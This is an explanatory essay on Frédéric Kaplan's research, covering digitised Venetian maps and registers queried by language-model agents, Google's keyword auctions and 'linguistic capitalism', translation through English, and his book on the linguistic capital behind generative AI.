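In Venice, Kaplan's group used old maps to find out where things were. Rémi Petitpierre, whose doctorate Kaplan and di Lenardo supervised, studied maps as cultural products that reflect politics, taste and convention. For *Studying Maps at Scale* (Petitpierre, 2025), he gathered 771,561 catalogue records and 99,715 images from 38 digital catalogues in 11 countries, covering 1492 to 1948. He trained software to recognise land features and symbols, then encoded 63 million signs and 25 million small fragments so that a computer could compare their appearance.

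The method identifies when the look of maps changed, such as when contour lines replaced hachures, the short strokes once used to show slopes. It also suggests that large cities developed distinctive styles and passed them on to other places. Petitpierre links the charting of the Atlantic to the slave trade and colonial expansion, and he links the number of maps published to military conflict. Historians already suspected many of these links, and his contribution is to trace them across a very large collection. It contains what libraries in 11 countries chose to keep and digitize, so it has the selection problem that Kaplan and di Lenardo described in 2017.

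### Asking the registers questions

Language models have come closest to fulfilling Kaplan's early promise that people could simply ask the archive a question. *LLM-Powered Agents for Navigating Venice's Historical Cadastre* (Karch, Saydaliev et al., 2025), which Kaplan co-authored, uses such models to query the registers of 1740 and 1808. The model writes a short program that searches the data, rather than answering from memory, and a historian can inspect the program afterwards.

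For simple questions, such as the total rent from a certain type of shop, the researchers used a small open model to write database queries. They gave it 100 questions about a simplified table of the 1740 data, ran each question four times and took the majority result. This result matched the correct answer exactly in 52% of cases, and in 79% after the model had seen three worked examples. Some of the answers that didn't match contained the right information in another form, such as a list of owners instead of the number of owners. None of the queries crashed, so there was no warning when an answer was wrong.

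A system of three agents handled harder questions. The first found the relevant entries, searching by exact spelling, then by similar spelling, then by meaning. The second planned the analysis, and the third wrote the code. Two of the 140 test questions were whether rents in 1740 varied with distance from the nearest square and which family gained the most buildings by 1808.

The researchers had no answer key for these questions, so they ran each one three times and checked whether the answers agreed. All three runs agreed on about 90% of yes-or-no and numerical questions, but on only about 60% of those that asked for a name. The researchers checked 79 consistent answers by hand and found 12 (15%) wrong. They took this as a sign that consistency is associated with accuracy, but showing that would also require the error rate for inconsistent answers.

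Many of the mistakes were in vocabulary. When asked about shops, the system included "magazzeno", a storage space. When it looked for buildings that had changed from homes to businesses, it searched for "negozio", the modern Italian word for a shop, but the registers use "bottega". The models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors.

However, a better model would not help when the question itself is flawed. One of the test questions is how many people lived within 100 metres of the nearest church in 1808. The register for that year lists owners but not tenants, so a program can count the people who owned property near a church but not the people who lived there.

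## Linguistic capitalism, from search advertising to language models

Kaplan had used robot experiments to study how a population comes to share words. In November 2011, he wrote about how a company makes money from words in an article for the French monthly *Le Monde diplomatique*, which introduced the term "linguistic capitalism". He set the idea out for academic readers in *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation* (2014). His example was Google, which he thought owed its popularity to one algorithm and its wealth to another.

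The first algorithm ranks search results. Some earlier search engines counted how often a word appeared on a page, which was easy to cheat. Google's co-founder Larry Page borrowed a principle from academic citation. A link to a page counts as a vote for it, and the vote weighs more if the linking page has many votes itself. The second algorithm sells the advertising shown with the results, one keyword at a time.

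### How a word gets a price

When someone searches for "vacation", many companies may want that person to visit their site. Kaplan described the three steps Google uses to choose between their ads.

1. Each advertiser bids on a keyword by stating the most it would pay for a click.
2. Google gives each ad a quality score from 1 to 10, based on such things as how well the ad fits the keyword, how often people click on it and how good the linked site is. The exact formula is secret, and Google can change it at any time.
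3. Google multiplies the bid by the score and ranks the ads by the result.

In this invented case, the lower bid wins:

| Ad | Bid per click | Quality score | Bid × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2.00 | 4 | 8 |
| B | €1.00 | 9 | 9 |

Advertiser A would have to bid more than €2.25 to overtake B. Google earns nothing until someone clicks, so it has good reason to prefer B's ad. If the scores were clicks per hundred views, B's ad could bring in up to €9 over those hundred views and A's only €8. The winner pays a little less than its bid, since the price depends on the runner-up. In the usual form of such an auction, B would pay just enough to stay ahead of A, 8 ÷ 9, or about €0.89 a click.

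Google ran an auction for every search, about three billion times a day in 2012. Kaplan called this the first global linguistic market and thought its prices indirectly reflected what was happening in the world. The prices of "snowboarding" and "bikini" rise and fall with the seasons, and the price of "gold" follows fears of a financial crisis. Advertisers can also bid on the names of dead people, such as Picasso and Freud.

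Keyword auctions were the core of Google's business, and Kaplan summed up what the company sold as "words". Its revenue was $9.72 billion in the third quarter of 2011 and $50 billion in 2012. His summary is a simplification, since the 2012 total also included banner and video advertising and the phones of Motorola Mobility, which Google bought that year.

The phrase "the price of a word" is also a little misleading. An advertiser who bids on "vacation" pays for a chance to reach a person who has just typed it, but doesn't own the word and can't stop anyone from using it. Jobin (2023) interviewed search-advertising professionals about how they decide what words are worth, and described an advertising logic that turns people's queries into keywords. A word's value depends on these professionals' work as well as on the algorithm.

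The artist and researcher Pip Thornton, who took the definition of linguistic capitalism from Kaplan's 2014 paper, showed how odd such prices are by printing poems as till receipts. One of them was Wordsworth's "Daffodils", as Thornton explained in We Make Money Not Art's *Linguistic capitalism. Has Google become an all powerful usurer of language?* The poem's "cloud" and "host" have nothing to do with computing, but companies that sell online storage would give both words a commercial value. Thornton also found it ironic that the framed receipts became art, so the words entered another market.

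### What a spelling correction is worth

Kaplan used the auction to explain why Google offers free services such as spelling correction and autocompletion. Few advertisers bid on misspelled words, so a search for "vacaton" earns Google almost nothing. Correcting it to "vacation" helps the user, but in Kaplan's view it also gives Google a word it can sell to advertisers. Autocompletion, which suggests the rest of a phrase, has a similar effect because it steers people from unusual expressions towards common ones.

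This describes an effect but leaves the motive open. A search engine without advertising would also correct spelling, since people want results for the word they meant. Google could also sell ads for the correct spelling without changing what the user typed. To show a commercial bias, a researcher would have to find pairs of phrases that are equally common but differ in price, and check whether Google suggests the more expensive one more often.

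Kaplan and Anna Jobin had raised this question in a preliminary study in 2013 and proposed the name "Google-ese" for the part of English that advertisers buy. A year later Kaplan conceded that autocompletion "may not be explicitly biased" towards valuable expressions. His 2026 book appears to go further. *Dans le capitalisme des mots* (Guillaud, 2026), a review of the book, quotes it as saying that the corrections follow the market value of expressions. This claim needs the kind of comparison described above.

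Google also runs services such as Gmail and Google Docs, where people write letters and reports rather than searches. Kaplan concluded that the company was building an "economy of expression", whereas other online businesses compete for people's attention. He argued that Google wanted lasting "linguistic relationships" with as many people as possible, so that it could track how language changes and mediate what they write.

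The contrast with attention is too sharp for search advertising, because Google gets paid only when someone notices an ad and clicks on it. It needs both the user's words and the user's attention. The idea fits language models much better. Their makers sell subscriptions or charge software developers by the token (a word or piece of a word), so the text is the product. Other companies have learned the rules of this game, as Kaplan wrote in 2014 that they would.

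### Translating through English

In January 2015, *Le Monde diplomatique* published a second article on Google's language business, *Il pleut des chats et des chiens* (Kaplan and Kianfar, 2015). Its title is a word-for-word French translation of "it's raining cats and dogs" and makes no sense in French. In December 2014, Kaplan and Dana Kianfar had asked Google Translate to put "Cette fille est jolie" ("This girl is pretty") into Italian. It produced "Questa ragazza è abbastanza" ("This girl is quite").

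The mistake is easy to explain if the program went through English. French "jolie" becomes "pretty", which can mean "attractive" or "fairly", and the program then translated the wrong sense into Italian as "abbastanza". A direct translation from "jolie" to "abbastanza" is implausible, so this sentence is strong evidence that Google was using English as a bridge for this pair of languages. One example cannot show how often such errors occurred.

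Using a bridge language is practical. A system for 80 languages needs 6,320 translators if it handles every pair directly in both directions, but only 158 if it goes through English, one into English and one out of it for each of the other 79 languages. Texts in both English and Icelandic are also easier to find than texts in both Icelandic and Swahili. The article's subtitle uses the phrase "linguistic imperialism", but English could become the bridge without anyone at Google intending it.

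Kaplan's larger worry was the effect on the target languages. The translator Barbara McClintock, in *Google Uses English as a "Pivot Language"*, explained that translating through English might bring English word order and turns of phrase into them. McClintock also credited Kaplan with coining "pivot language", but translators were using the term long before. The target languages would change only if people read many such translations and adopted their phrasing. Readers are more likely to laugh at one strange Italian sentence than to copy it. The errors that could spread are those that sound slightly foreign but still make sense.

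More recent figures on the web's languages leave the matter open. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at about 20–27% of web content. It disputes the common claim of more than 50%, partly because such counts overlook multilingual sites. But it also calls AI-boosted translation the internet's new lingua franca. If many pages in other languages are translations from English, they could carry English habits into those languages even as the share of English pages falls.

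### Can algorithms change a language?

The 2014 paper gives a more general account of how this might happen. Kaplan divided the text on the web into "primary resources", which people wrote entirely by themselves, and "secondary resources", in which algorithms had played an important part. Secondary resources already included spam, machine translations, automatic summaries, articles generated from databases, and Wikipedia pages edited by bots. They also included the output of "text-spinning" programs, which reword a text so that it turns up in more searches.

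These texts have oddities that a human reader may notice but software usually misses. A statistical model trained on the web therefore learns them, and an autocompletion program built on it may suggest them to people. If people accept the suggestions, their own writing carries the oddities back onto the web, and the next model learns from that. Kaplan asked whether the resulting language might one day resemble a pidgin, a simplified language that forms between groups without a common one, or a creole, a full language that can grow out of a pidgin.

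Kaplan presented this as a hypothesis and called for tools to monitor it. The premise has held up well, since programs now write far more of the web than they did in 2014. The prediction is harder to assess. In *Konzepte für den Gegenwartsdiskurs* (Kaden, 2014), a review of the paper, Ben Kaden thought it hardly surprising that language would change as people communicate through digital systems. Almost any new medium brings new words and habits, so Kaplan's claim is more interesting if it means that particular quirks of the software, or the prices of keywords, determine which changes catch on.

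This is difficult to test because a word can become more common for several reasons. If a word that language models use often spreads through published articles, the models may have written more of the articles. If it spreads through unscripted speech, people have probably picked it up themselves, but the increase may have begun before the models appeared. A good test would follow the word over many years and compare people who use the models heavily with similar people who don't. Testing the economic half of Kaplan's claim would also require checking whether expensive words spread faster than cheap ones.

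In Kaplan's own language games, copying alone could spread a word among the agents. Accepting a suggestion from a program is a little like copying, which is a reason to take the mechanism seriously. But people also talk to friends, read old books and deliberately avoid expressions that sound like a machine, so we can't judge how strong the effect is from this comparison.

Kaplan's later chapter "Autocatalyse et hyperstition" appeared in the section on language of *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), edited by Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux. Both terms in the title name self-reinforcing processes. In chemistry, an autocatalytic reaction is one whose product speeds it up. The 2014 loop would be autocatalytic if each batch of machine text made it easier to produce and spread the next.

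"Hyperstition" combines "hype" and "superstition". In *Who's Afraid of (Left) Hyperstitions?*, Avanessian and Hennig define hyperstitions as fictions that bring about the conditions for their own truth. A false belief that changes nothing would remain a superstition. They cite the philosopher Nick Land, who called the process a "positive feedback circuit" that includes culture. For example, if people widely predict that everyone will soon write with AI, schools and employers may buy the software to avoid falling behind, and the prediction then comes true partly because they believed it.

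### *Dealers de mots* and the value of a text collection

In *Dealers de mots* ("Dealers in words"), a short book from the French publisher Actes Sud, Kaplan applied his theory to generative AI. According to Guillaud, he presents generative AI as a continuation of Google's story. The company used the profits from its auctions to fund projects that did not have to make money, and it kept collecting text. Google Books alone scanned more than 40 million volumes, which Kaplan equates with 820 million years of work. That comes to about 20 years per book, which seems far too high for most books even if he counts editing and printing.

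Google's researchers also invented the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. But it was OpenAI's ChatGPT that showed the public in November 2022 what a language model could produce from such a collection of text. OpenAI did not have Google's store of language data, so it collected text from the web, as Google had done.

In 2014 Kaplan had described linguistic capital as the amount of language data a company handles every day. The book gives a more exact measure, the combined length of all the token sequences to which a company has exclusive access. In symbols, the linguistic capital of company *a* is

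K(a) = Σ length(s), summed over every sequence s that only *a* can use.

Suppose a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens from the public web and 200 billion tokens from messages that nobody else can read. Its linguistic capital is 200 billion tokens, because its rivals can use the public web too. If it pays a newspaper for exclusive use of an archive of five billion tokens, its capital rises to 205 billion. If the newspaper then sells the archive to a second company, the first company's capital drops back to 200 billion, although its model is no worse.

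The measure captures a company's advantage over rivals, not the quality of its model. It helps explain why AI companies look for private sources now that they have all harvested the web. It is less helpful for explaining ChatGPT, which came from a company with little text of its own. It also counts a billion tokens of spam the same as a billion tokens of good journalism, although Guillaud stresses, in an account of the book, that companies give more weight to some kinds of text, especially the press.

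Machine-written text is a worse problem because a company can have its own model generate trillions of tokens and keep them private. By a literal reading of the definition, it could then raise its linguistic capital as much as it liked without learning anything from anyone. Kaplan's old distinction between primary and secondary resources would help if the measure counted only text that people wrote or that added something new. Guillaud also notes that the differences between models now depend more on how companies tune and train them, including by reinforcement, than on the text those companies collect.

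### Renting the ability to write

The book's economic argument is that language models separate the value of a text from the work of writing it. A journalist who spends a week on an article gets paid once, if at all, while a company can train a model on the article and use what the model learned in any number of later answers. In Guillaud's words, people then "rent" their capacity for expression from companies that built it out of other people's writing.

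A defender of the companies could argue that human writers also learn from books without paying the authors for every sentence they later write. The argument has some merit, because nobody owns a language. But a human reader usually buys or borrows the book, and can't replace thousands of writers at once. The disagreement is mainly about whether this difference in scale should change the rules. Kaplan's theory gives a reason to think it should, because if collected text is capital, the people who produced it have supplied something valuable and can reasonably ask for a share.

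Guillaud also discusses a risk of linguistic atrophy, in which people lose some of their command of language as they leave more writing to machines. Many institutions rely on writing being hard. A teacher sets an essay because composing it forces the student to think, and the essay loses much of its value as evidence of that thinking if a program can write it in seconds. Journalism, law and the evaluation of scientific work face similar problems.

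It does not follow that people are already writing worse. People who have a model draft every letter probably get less practice, but those who study its corrections to their writing in a second language might improve. To find out, researchers would need to test how people write without help before and after months of using a model, and compare them with people who didn't use one. They could learn little about people's own ability from texts written with the model.

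Kaplan also fears that the competition for linguistic capital will harm archives and research by closing collections that scholars had worked to open. If text is a precious resource linked to national sovereignty, he writes, it may seem "irresponsible" to offer it freely to anyone. He adds that the large AI companies never publish the text collections that matter most for training their models.

This conclusion is awkward for Kaplan, who spent years arguing for open access in Venice. By the book's measure, the 1808 land register became worthless as linguistic capital when his colleagues released it for anyone to reuse, even though the release made it more useful to historians. Closing such a collection would hurt researchers but do little harm to companies that already have trillions of tokens from elsewhere. A library could instead allow research and forbid commercial training, but it would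 struggle to detect a company that broke the rule.

### Is the theory political enough?

In a later article, *La liste* (2026), Guillaud wrote that Kaplan's book often seemed "depoliticised". He contrasted it with a book by Cécile Alduy, a professor of literature at Stanford, on the words that US federal agencies removed from their websites and documents after President Trump's orders of January 2025. The orders told agencies to end diversity programmes but did not say how to identify them, so officials searched for particular words. Journalists at the *New York Times* worked out which terms were disappearing and published a list, which some officials then treated as official. Alduy counted 483 terms across the various lists.

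The government removed these words by order, and a theory about companies and prices explains little about such a decision. Guillaud therefore treats Alduy's book as a complement to Kaplan's. His criticism fairly describes what the theory leaves out, but the theory still has political use. *A critique of linguistic capitalism*, an earlier article, argued that selling words gives Google unprecedented power over them and, through them, over public debate. Kaplan's worry about national control of language data is also political.

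On regulation, Guillaud reports that the book mostly diagnoses the problem: the trade in language has few rules apart from intellectual property law, and companies exploit the gaps in that law. Kaplan is concerned with who owns language and who profits from it, rather than with AI escaping human control. He does not tell people to avoid the technology, and he has his own students build software with language models.
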